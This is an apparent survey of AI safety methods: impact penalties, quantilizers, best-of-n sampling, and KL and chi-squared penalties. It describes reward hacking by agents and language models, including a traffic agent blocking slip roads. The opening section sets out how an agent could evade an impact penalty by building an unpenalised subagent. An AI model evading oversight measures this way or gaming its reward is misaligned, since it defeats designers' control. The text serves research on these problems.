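Stuart Armstrong gives an example in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020). A robot's task is to get a blue button pressed at the end of a long corridor, and it does not matter which robot presses it. Any robot that enters one of the alcoves along the corridor gains the power to teleport anywhere. To discourage the robot from gaining this power, the designers add one auxiliary goal, reaching a red button that only a teleporting robot can get to. A step towards an alcove means the robot could reach the red button sooner, and a step away means it would take longer. Both changes count as impact, so the robot zigzags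 down the corridor, always staying two moves from the nearest alcove.

Now suppose the first robot can build a second one from parts lying nearby. During construction it stays two moves from an alcove, so its penalty is zero. Afterwards it does nothing forever. Its penalty is still zero, because AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that step. Meanwhile the second robot walks into an alcove and teleports to the blue button. The first robot does better this way whenever building takes at least three fewer turns than walking.

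Comparing longer predictions of the future closes some of these loopholes but not all. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, Armstrong has the first robot give the second a conditional program. If the first robot ever tries to reach the red button, the second must keep the first's chances of reaching it exactly as they were. Otherwise, the second can do anything. The penalty depends on how well the first robot would do if it tried, which the program leaves unchanged. The first robot never tries, so the second is free to act without raising the penalty.

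How much the trick achieves depends on the design of the penalty.

| Penalty | What the agent gains by building a second agent |
|---|---|
| Compared with doing nothing at this step | Almost complete freedom for the second agent |
| Compared with never having acted, counting gains in ability | The second agent can become powerful, but must not carry out the auxiliary goals itself |
| Compared with never having acted, counting losses in ability | Very little, because the first agent still cannot give up its own abilities |
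| Compared with never having acted, counting both | Power, if the two agents can satisfy both sets of conditions at once |

Penalties on losses survive best, but those are the ones that rarely discouraged gaining power in the first place.

An obvious repair is to count the second agent's abilities too, but the designers would then have to define an agent. Armstrong imagines replacing the second robot with a boulder rolling past the red button. The boulder's momentum stops it from turning towards the button, just as a fixed program would stop a robot. A rule that counts the robot but not the boulder is hard to write. The trick can also work without a second machine, because a robot that jams its own steering can roll straight past the red button without ever becoming able to press it.

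One commenter on Armstrong's example, who was writing a series on the subject, called this "the primary remaining open challenge in impact measurement". The grid and SafeLife experiments provide no evidence either way, because agents in those worlds could not build other agents.

### When every action looks large

Suppose opening a window shifts some air by a millimetre, and chaos in the weather doubles the difference every day. After 30 days, the difference is more than 1,000 kilometres. If a penalty compared the exact position of everything a month later, opening the window would count for about as much as demolishing the house, and the penalty would give the agent no reason to prefer opening the window.

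In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues tested a simple penalty on every cell that differed from its starting value. It worked well in the three tasks where little moved by itself, and in two of them it led to fewer side effects than AUP, though also to less reward. In the fourth task, new cells appeared at random whatever the agent did, and the penalty counted those too. The agent wandered erratically and usually earned no reward.

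AUP handled the random cells because it compares average prospects, which hardly change when one patch of the grid develops differently. Armstrong and Levinstein's measures avoid the problem in a similar way, by comparing probabilities, but they may fail to count harm to victims the agent cannot identify in advance.

### Choosing the weight

A penalty needs a weight high enough to deter harm and low enough to permit useful work. Suppose a careful plan has a task score of 1 and an impact of 0.2, while a careless plan scores 1.1 and has an impact of 0.5. Doing nothing scores 0. The agent picks the careful plan for any weight μ between 0.33 and 5, so a suitable weight is easy to find. But if the careful plan's impact is 0.45, only weights between 2 and 2.22 work. At 0.46 no weight works, because any weight that makes the careless plan worse than the careful one also makes doing nothing better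 than both.

In AUP's first experiments, the agent never finished its task when the penalty's weight, λ, was above 1. This limit came from how the penalty was scaled. Reaching the goal ended the episode and reduced the agent's ability to pursue every auxiliary goal to zero, so the last step had a scaled penalty of exactly 1 and a total reward of 1 − λ. In the box world, side effects returned when λ was small. Turner and colleagues concluded that designers could apparently start with a high λ and lower it until the agent became useful. Armstrong and Levinstein had doubted that this procedure was safe. It worked where the λ at which the agent became useful was well above the λ at which side effects returned.

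In SafeLife, a final penalty weight of 0.1 worked well, 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and higher values made it stop moving. Timing also mattered, because if the weight is too high early in training, an agent can escape the penalty by doing nothing before it has found a way to do the task without side effects. Overman and Bayati's method adjusts the weight automatically, so nobody has to guess it, but it finds the right weight by letting some violations happen.

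### Tasks that are meant to change a lot

If an impact penalty is weak enough to allow a large benefit, it can be too weak to prevent serious harm. Suppose an AI scores 1 point for curing a disease that kills a thousand people a year, and its impact measure counts the people whose lives turn out differently. Saving a thousand people has an impact of 1,000, so the penalty per person must be below 0.001 points or the AI will do nothing. At 0.0004 points per person, the cure scores 0.6 after the penalty, and the penalty for a trial that kills 50 people is 0.02. The AI would go ahead with the trial if it raised the chance of finding the cure by five percentage points, because that would add 0.03 to its expected score.

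Measuring impact against a world in which the agent never acted can also encourage the agent to undo the cure afterwards. Designers could exempt the intended change from the penalty, but a cure would also lead to larger pension bills, fewer hospice jobs and the birth of people who would otherwise never have existed, and someone has to decide which of these effects belong to the task.

Yudkowsky wanted any concept of low impact to allow very large useful acts. An AI limited to small changes might be safe, but it could not stop someone else from building a dangerous one.

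### Can anyone define impact without human values?

Part of the appeal of impact penalties is that designers might not have to explain what people care about. A commenter on Arbital argued that it would be better for an AI to learn to predict which changes people would call problematic, and avoid those. If the AI can understand what a big change is, it can use that idea in its predictions. For example, if 1% of big changes turn out to be important, the AI can give every big change at least a 1% chance of being a problem. On this view, a good learner would do no worse than an AI with a hand-written impact measure, and might do much better.

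Yudkowsky replied that the AI might learn a peculiar version of the idea that worked on familiar cases but failed on a strange one, just as a pattern of static can fool an image classifier. A planner searching for high-scoring plans would tend to find such cases. He also doubted that people could check everything the AI flagged. A team of ten who each did 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day could look at 440 items, so they would miss a catastrophe ranked 1,000th on the list. If impact has a simple core that people can understand, he would rather they wrote it down.

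AUP's random goals are the best evidence that such a core exists. They contained no information about boxes, vases or people, yet using them protected all three. In SafeLife, however, Turner and colleagues also tried an auxiliary goal made from a random combination of the pixels, without the network that had learned to summarise the grid. This worked about as well as AUP in the task with random new cells but made little difference in the others. A penalty apparently doesn't need to include human values, but it does need a sensible description of the world, which somebody has to supply.

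No neutral measure could get some cases right. Wiping a disk of random numbers is physically much the same as wiping a disk of family photographs, and a measure based on random goals would score the two alike. The same applies to the pig and the hay bale. Overman and Bayati's method uses AUP's formula but isn't neutral when its overseers are language models, because their outputs reflect human judgements.

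An impact penalty can be useful without being entirely neutral, as long as it is easier to specify than everything people value. Turner and colleagues describe one such approach, by Rohin Shah and others, in which an agent infers preferences from the state in which it finds the world. For example, it might infer from a town's parks that the residents value them.

### Worlds an agent cannot fully see

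Osogami (2025) argues in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* that existing impact measures work only in fairly simple environments such as grid worlds. These measures compare states of the world, but an advanced agent in an open-ended environment can observe only a small part of the world's state. It can calculate only how its own estimates have changed, so if it breaks a vase without noticing, the breakage adds nothing to the penalty.

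Large worlds are an easier problem for impact penalties than worlds the agent can only partly see. Exact relative reachability is impractical in large worlds, but AUP needs only one value function per auxiliary goal, and it worked in SafeLife, which has billions of states. Turner and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that nobody had yet tested AUP where the agent could not see everything relevant. They had earlier suggested that a few auxiliary goals related to the agent's work might be enough in such worlds. An agent that had learned to look after vases, clean floors and run machinery would then be penalised for interfering with any of them.

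Overman and Bayati's reviewers come closer to an answer, since they judged patches after seeing only four files each. Overman and Bayati's method doesn't need a complete description of the world, but someone has to notice the violations. In the software test, the experimenters knew about every security hole because they had asked for them.

Osogami would limit what agents do instead of measuring what they change, because an agent can always observe its own actions. If long experience shows that sequences of up to, say, 99 actions without human involvement carry very low risk, regulators could allow 100. This avoids the problem of hidden states, but the limit doesn't distinguish 100 harmless actions from 100 steps towards a disaster until experience shows the difference. It also depends on people recognising and excluding any action that is dangerous on its own.

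## Can an AI be made to optimise less hard?

Designers can leave a flawed objective as it is and limit how hard the agent pursues it. Most methods keep the agent close to a base distribution, a range of ordinary behaviour that people already trust. This can cap the risk of a disaster that nobody has thought to describe, provided ordinary behaviour is already very safe. It is harder to tell how far an agent can optimise a given objective before the results get worse, though researchers have begun to measure this in experiments on language models.

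### Picking at random from the best ordinary actions

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* while working at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains, the agent makes a random choice from the best-scoring part of a base distribution:

1. Start with a base distribution D, such as how likely a person would be to take each possible action.
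2. Rank the actions by expected score.
3. Keep the highest-ranked actions that together make up a fraction q of the base distribution.
4. Draw one of these at random, in the same proportions as in D.

Suppose the owner of the coin tray usually turns the coins by hand, sometimes uses the gripper, and very rarely uses the press that crushes the vase.

| Plan | Expected heads | Owner | Quantilizer, q = 10% | Maximiser |
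|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 6.0 | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Gripper | 7.2 | 29.9% | 99% | 0% |
| Press | 7.6 | 0.1% | 1% | 100% |

The top 10% of the owner's behaviour consists of every use of the press (0.1%) and enough uses of the gripper to make up the other 9.9%. The quantilizer gets 7.2 heads on average, compared with the owner's 6.4, and crushes the vase one time in a hundred.

### Why the risk has a ceiling

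The press became ten times as likely, which is the most that can happen to any action when q is 10%. A quantilizer discards most of the base distribution and scales up what remains by 1/q, so the probability Q(a) that it takes an action a satisfies

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now let c(a) be the harm an action does, which is zero or more. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

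Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ D(a) × c(a)

The left side is the quantilizer's expected harm, and the right side is 1/q times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour. If ordinary behaviour causes a catastrophe one time in a million and q is 1%, the quantilizer's risk of causing one is at most one in ten thousand. A maximiser would take the catastrophic action whenever that action scored highest.

The proof works for any c, so nobody has to know which actions are harmful or why. An impact penalty, by contrast, needs a definition of change. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with the same ceiling on each action's probability has a higher expected score, because the expected score is highest when the top-scoring actions get as much probability as the ceiling allows.

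The ceiling also applies to indirect dangers, such as building a maximiser. A satisficer can build one, but a quantilizer with a q of 1% will do so at most a hundred times as often as the people it is based on, who may never do it.

### How small should the fraction be?

A smaller q gives better scores and a weaker guarantee. Carey (2019), in *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?*, sets out the trade-off. If ordinary behaviour does an average amount k of harm that the objective leaves out, then

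expected true value ≥ (average score of the top fraction q) − k/q

Suppose the scores of ordinary actions are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and k is 0.05.

| q | Average score | Most hidden harm possible | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 5.00 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 10% | 9.50 | 0.50 | 9.00 |
| 1% | 9.95 | 5.00 | 4.95 |
| 0.1% | 10.00 | 50.00 | −40.00 |

Here 10% is the best choice. If k, the average harm that the objective leaves out, were 5, plain imitation would give the best guarantee. Designers therefore need an estimate of k.

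The formula also assumes that the objective leaves out only harms. Suppose half of all ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. Ordinary behaviour is harmless on average, but the top-scoring half might consist entirely of the harmful actions. Carey proves that when hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee. Hidden effects may normally be like this for an agent whose actions have large, complicated consequences.

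### Repeated choices and unfamiliar tasks

The ceiling applies to each decision separately, so the total risk grows with the number of decisions. An agent with a one in ten thousand chance of causing a catastrophe per decision has a 63% chance of causing at least one over ten thousand decisions. People with a one in a million chance per decision would have a 1% chance over the same number of decisions.

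Harm that depends on a combination of actions is a more serious problem. Suppose an AI writes a program in 20 steps, each time choosing from the better half of what a human programmer might do next. Each step is at most twice as likely as it would be for the programmer, but a particular sequence of 20 steps can be about a million (2²⁰) times as likely. The AI could therefore be almost certain to write a dangerous program that the programmer would write once in a million attempts.

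The AI could instead rank complete programs and choose from the top 1%. The multiplier is then 100 regardless of the number of steps, but the AI also gains less, because choosing from the top 1% amounts to log₂ 100 = 6.6 bits of optimisation in total, or only a third of a bit per step.

A quantilizer is also a poor tool for a task that nobody has done before. If researchers would find a workable cure for a disease once in 10¹² attempts, q has to be around 10⁻¹² before the agent is likely to choose that cure. At that setting, the ceiling on the probability of a one-in-a-million catastrophe is far above 100%, so the ceiling provides no guarantee. If the base distribution gives the cure zero probability, the agent will never choose it at any setting.

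Even for familiar tasks, the base distribution has to be very safe. If ordinary behaviour causes the harm one time in fifty, a quantilizer with a q of 1% may cause it every time.

### A test in three games

Carey tested quantilizers on three video games with flawed scores. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line on a hill, but its score rewarded being far to the right. In another, a one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its score rewarded leaning. In the third, a pinball game, players could collect points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating.

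The agents trained to maximise these scores exploited all three flaws. The hopping robot leaned forward and fell over. Carey's quantilizers, which learned to imitate only the best-scoring fraction of recorded human games, all achieved better true results than the maximisers.

The quantilizers compared less well with an agent that imitated every recording. A quantilizer with a q of 1% was much better than plain imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse in the other two games, including pinball, the only game where the theory offered a guarantee. A shortage of data may partly explain the result, since the top 1% of 380 pinball recordings is about four games. The guarantee also applies only to an exact quantilizer, and Carey's agents were approximations.

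### Keeping the best of n answers

Developers of language models often use *best-of-n*, a method closely related to the quantilizer. The model generates n answers to a question, a second model called a *reward model* scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

Best-of-n sampling can choose an answer only if it is among the n samples, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's ordinary probability. The same proof applies with n in place of 1/q, so best-of-100 has the same upper bound as a quantilizer with q = 1%. The bound is useful for rare disasters but not for common mistakes. If a model gets 30% of answers wrong, 100 times that is more than 100%, so the bound doesn't limit the error rate at all.

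*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measured how far quality can fall. A small Llama model answered questions from three sets of reasoning problems, and a reward model picked the answer it scored highest from up to 512 answers to each question. As the number of answers grew, accuracy rose and then fell, because a larger sample contains more strange answers that the reward model overrates.

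Yu and colleagues' remedy, which they call *caution*, trains another network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unusual, so they subtract its prediction error from the score:

cautious score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Problems | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward model with caution, n = 512 | Caution alone, n = 512 |
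|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder maths) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

Selecting by caution alone means ignoring the reward model's score and picking the most typical answer. This gave the best results at n = 512 on two of the three sets, which suggests that this reward model added little there. Yu and colleagues trained the caution network only on GSM8K, but it also worked on other kinds of problem.

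### Why rewarding entropy spreads out the choices

*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) points out that a plain maximiser never needs to randomise, because the average value of its options can't exceed the value of the best one.

A reward for entropy changes this. The earlier link between utility and codes can be rearranged as

expected utility + entropy = log₂ Z − D(Q‖P), where P(s) = 2^u(s) / Z

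The right side is highest when the agent's distribution Q equals P, so the best policy is now P, which gives every option some probability. In the example of four states with utilities of 3, 2, 1 and 0, P scores 2.27 + 1.64 = 3.91, while choosing the best state with certainty scores 3 + 0 = 3.

Designers can adjust the spread by multiplying the entropy by a weight τ, which makes each probability proportional to 2^(u(s)/τ). Raising τ from 1 to 2, for example, lowers the best state's probability from 53% to 39%.

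An agent can choose in this way without comparing all its options. In Ortega and colleagues' procedure, the agent draws options at random until it accepts one. The probability of accepting an option depends on how far that option's utility falls short of the maximum. With τ at 1, the agent in the example would accept the best state every time it drew it, the second best half the time, the third a quarter of the time and the fourth an eighth of the time. In a simulation with a million options, Ortega and colleagues found that each extra unit of search increased utility by less than the last.

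### The KL penalty in language models

A reward for entropy treats all options as equally trustworthy, which would push a language model towards random strings of text. Developers therefore penalise KL divergence from a base distribution instead:

expected score − β × D(agent‖base)

The best policy then gives each action a probability proportional to

D(a) × 2^(score of a / β)

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this as the standard objective in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to score well on those predictions while staying close to an earlier version of itself. Marklund and colleagues' Goldilocks' Law concerns the same trade-off.

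The penalty has to apply to the agent's whole distribution over actions. An agent could instead score each action separately, with a bonus for ordinary actions, and take the one with the highest total. The forum post *when to use quantilization* notes that such an agent still tends to settle on one fixed action, which could do unlimited hidden harm.

Unlike a quantilizer, a KL penalty doesn't cap how much more likely an individual action can become than it was under the base model. Suppose the base model takes some loophole once in a million times, all other actions score the same, and the penalty's weight β is 1. If the loophole scores 10 points more, the agent takes it about 2% of the time. If it scores 30 points more, the agent takes it more than 99.9% of the time. A quantilizer with a q of 1% takes it at most once in ten thousand times in both cases, because it uses scores only to rank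 actions.

### How a small KL divergence can hide a huge score

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the proxy's errors are sometimes enormous. They treat the proxy score as the true value plus an error, and consider how quickly the chance of an error falls as its size grows. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t, and *light-tailed* otherwise.

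Suppose an agent behaves like the base model except that, with probability 10/t, it produces an answer scoring above t. This raises its average score by roughly 10 or more, since 10/t × t = 10. Its KL divergence from the base model depends on how rarely the base model produces such answers. In the table, the base model exceeds t with probability 1/t³ in the heavy-tailed case and 1/2ᵗ in the light-tailed case.

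| Score t | How often the agent exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.5 bits | 9.5 bits |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.2 bits | 9.9 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0004 bits | 10.0 bits |

If the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, the agent can gain 10 points on average while barely diverging from the base model, by exploiting a larger error less often. The same is true of any larger gain, so the average proxy score can rise without limit while the penalty shrinks towards zero. If true value is light-tailed, its average ends up no higher than the base model's, because the agent behaves almost identically.

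If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty makes true value rise without limit.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two open reward models. They scored 30,000 random strings and 16,000 answers from a Llama model, and most of the score distributions appeared light-tailed. They also searched for text with an unusually high score. If a model output the best string from this search 1% of the time, that would add about 19 bits of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. So the trick in the table would not have worked with that string, though a stronger search might find a better one.

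Light tails do not make a reward model safe. Other researchers have seen quality fall when optimising against reward models of this general type, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on an answer's true value. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers correctly, but makes large errors on mediocre ones, in both directions and averaging zero. The highest scores then all go to mediocre answers.

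The theorem also shows only that bad policies with high scores exist. Training might not find them, and Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow. Designers can rule out the problem by capping the reward, but a cap can distort the goal. A share-trading agent with capped rewards would receive the same penalty for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Heavy-tailed errors can affect quantilizers too. Kwa and colleagues also studied an agent that chooses at random among actions scoring above a threshold, as a quantilizer does. If the errors in the scores are independent of true value and sufficiently heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true value of the chosen actions back to that of the base distribution. Optimising harder then gains nothing, but the ceiling on harm still holds.

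### Limiting the situations an agent gets into

A KL penalty on actions can also miss harm that builds up over time. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives the example of an AI that controls a diabetic patient's insulin, with a proxy objective that rewards lower spending. The AI gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, so every action looks almost normal, but the patient's blood sugar drifts far outside the healthy range.

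Laidlaw and colleagues therefore compare *occupancy*, the share of time an agent spends in each state, or taking each action in each state. They also replace KL divergence with the chi-squared (χ²) divergence:

χ² = average over the agent's behaviour of (agent's share ÷ base policy's share − 1)

χ² divergence penalises visits to rare states much more heavily than KL divergence does. If the base policy spends a millionth of its time in some state and the agent spends 1%, that state adds 0.13 bits to the KL divergence but 100 to χ². In the heavy-tailed example above, the agent that exceeds a score of 1,000 has a KL divergence of 0.2 bits and a χ² of about 100,000. A χ² penalty therefore blocks that strategy, and it does so in general if the proxy score has a finite variance under the base policy. Measuring occupancy would not be enough without χ², because Kwa and colleagues' argument also applies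 to KL divergence between occupancies.

Laidlaw and colleagues call a proxy *r-correlated* if it has a correlation of r with the true reward in the situations the base policy gets into. They prove that

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) × χ²)]

for any agent that never enters a situation the base policy never enters. Each improvement is measured from the base policy, in standard deviations of the reward. With r at 0.8, a proxy improvement of 2 and a χ² of 5, the true reward must improve by at least 0.82. If χ² is 25, the guarantee disappears.

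They tested the method in five environments. In a traffic simulator, for example, the goal was for self-driving cars to shorten everyone's journeys, but the proxy reward was average speed. Without a penalty, the cars learned to block the slip roads so that traffic already on the motorway could go faster. The table gives the true reward (higher is better).

| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
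|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The largest gain over the usual penalty was in the insulin task, where harm accumulates. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two ways of measuring behaviour are equivalent, so any gain had to come from switching from KL to χ², which helped slightly. The choice of how to measure behaviour should matter more for language models that act over many steps.

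These figures show each method at its best setting, which Laidlaw and colleagues found by checking the true reward. Designers outside a laboratory cannot do that. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) raise this objection in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* and report another weakness. Agents trained with the method sometimes entered situations that the base policy never did, where the guarantee does not apply. This happened because the network that estimates χ² had received too little training, and longer training greatly reduced the problem.

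Liu and colleagues' method trains the agent against the worst true reward that has the assumed correlation, r, with the proxy. In the example with a χ² of 5, this raises the guaranteed minimum improvement in true reward from 0.82 to 1.0. Their agents had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' in the environments they tested, but designers still have to guess r.

### How far can optimisation go before results get worse?

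Optimising a flawed proxy harder can make true performance rise and then fall, but other patterns are possible. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. This proxy still ranks the answers perfectly, so picking its top choice from a larger set never does harm. Under other conditions, true performance can fall from the start, or fall and then recover. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which a decline is inevitable for methods like best-of-n, and introduces a procedure for choosing the setting that gives the best true performance.

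In 2023, Leo Gao and colleagues found that the true reward of language models first rose with the square root of their KL divergence from the base model and later fell. They could not find a clear rule for how this depended on the amount of human feedback. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, supply one. They prove that, in a simplified model,

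true gain ≤ 1.18 × σ × √min(K, log₂(1 + 2pM))

K is the KL divergence in bits, M is the number of comparisons between answers, p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. Comparisons can identify the best answers only among those people have compared. Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data cannot support any further gain, and more optimisation risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

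Suppose p is one in a thousand. With 300,000 comparisons, the limit on useful divergence is 9.2 bits and the largest possible gain is 3.6 standard deviations. Ten times as many comparisons raise these only to 12.6 bits and 4.2 standard deviations. So collecting more feedback lets designers safely optimise only slightly harder.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with up to 300,000 comparisons of answers to 1,000 questions. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of human judges, and models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters as the proxies. A curve based on the square root of log M explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. The curve still fit when they added noise to the comparisons, and it fit for both best-of-n and the reweighting that a KL penalty produces.

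This partly answers Maier and colleagues, who argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance. The rule predicts how the useful amount of optimisation grows with the data, but it relies on a model in which true rewards follow a bell curve and are independent of one another. The rule also concerns average quality, and comparisons may contain no information about rare disasters. The largest dataset contained 600,000 answers, so a behaviour that the base model shows once in a million answers would more likely than not be missing from it.
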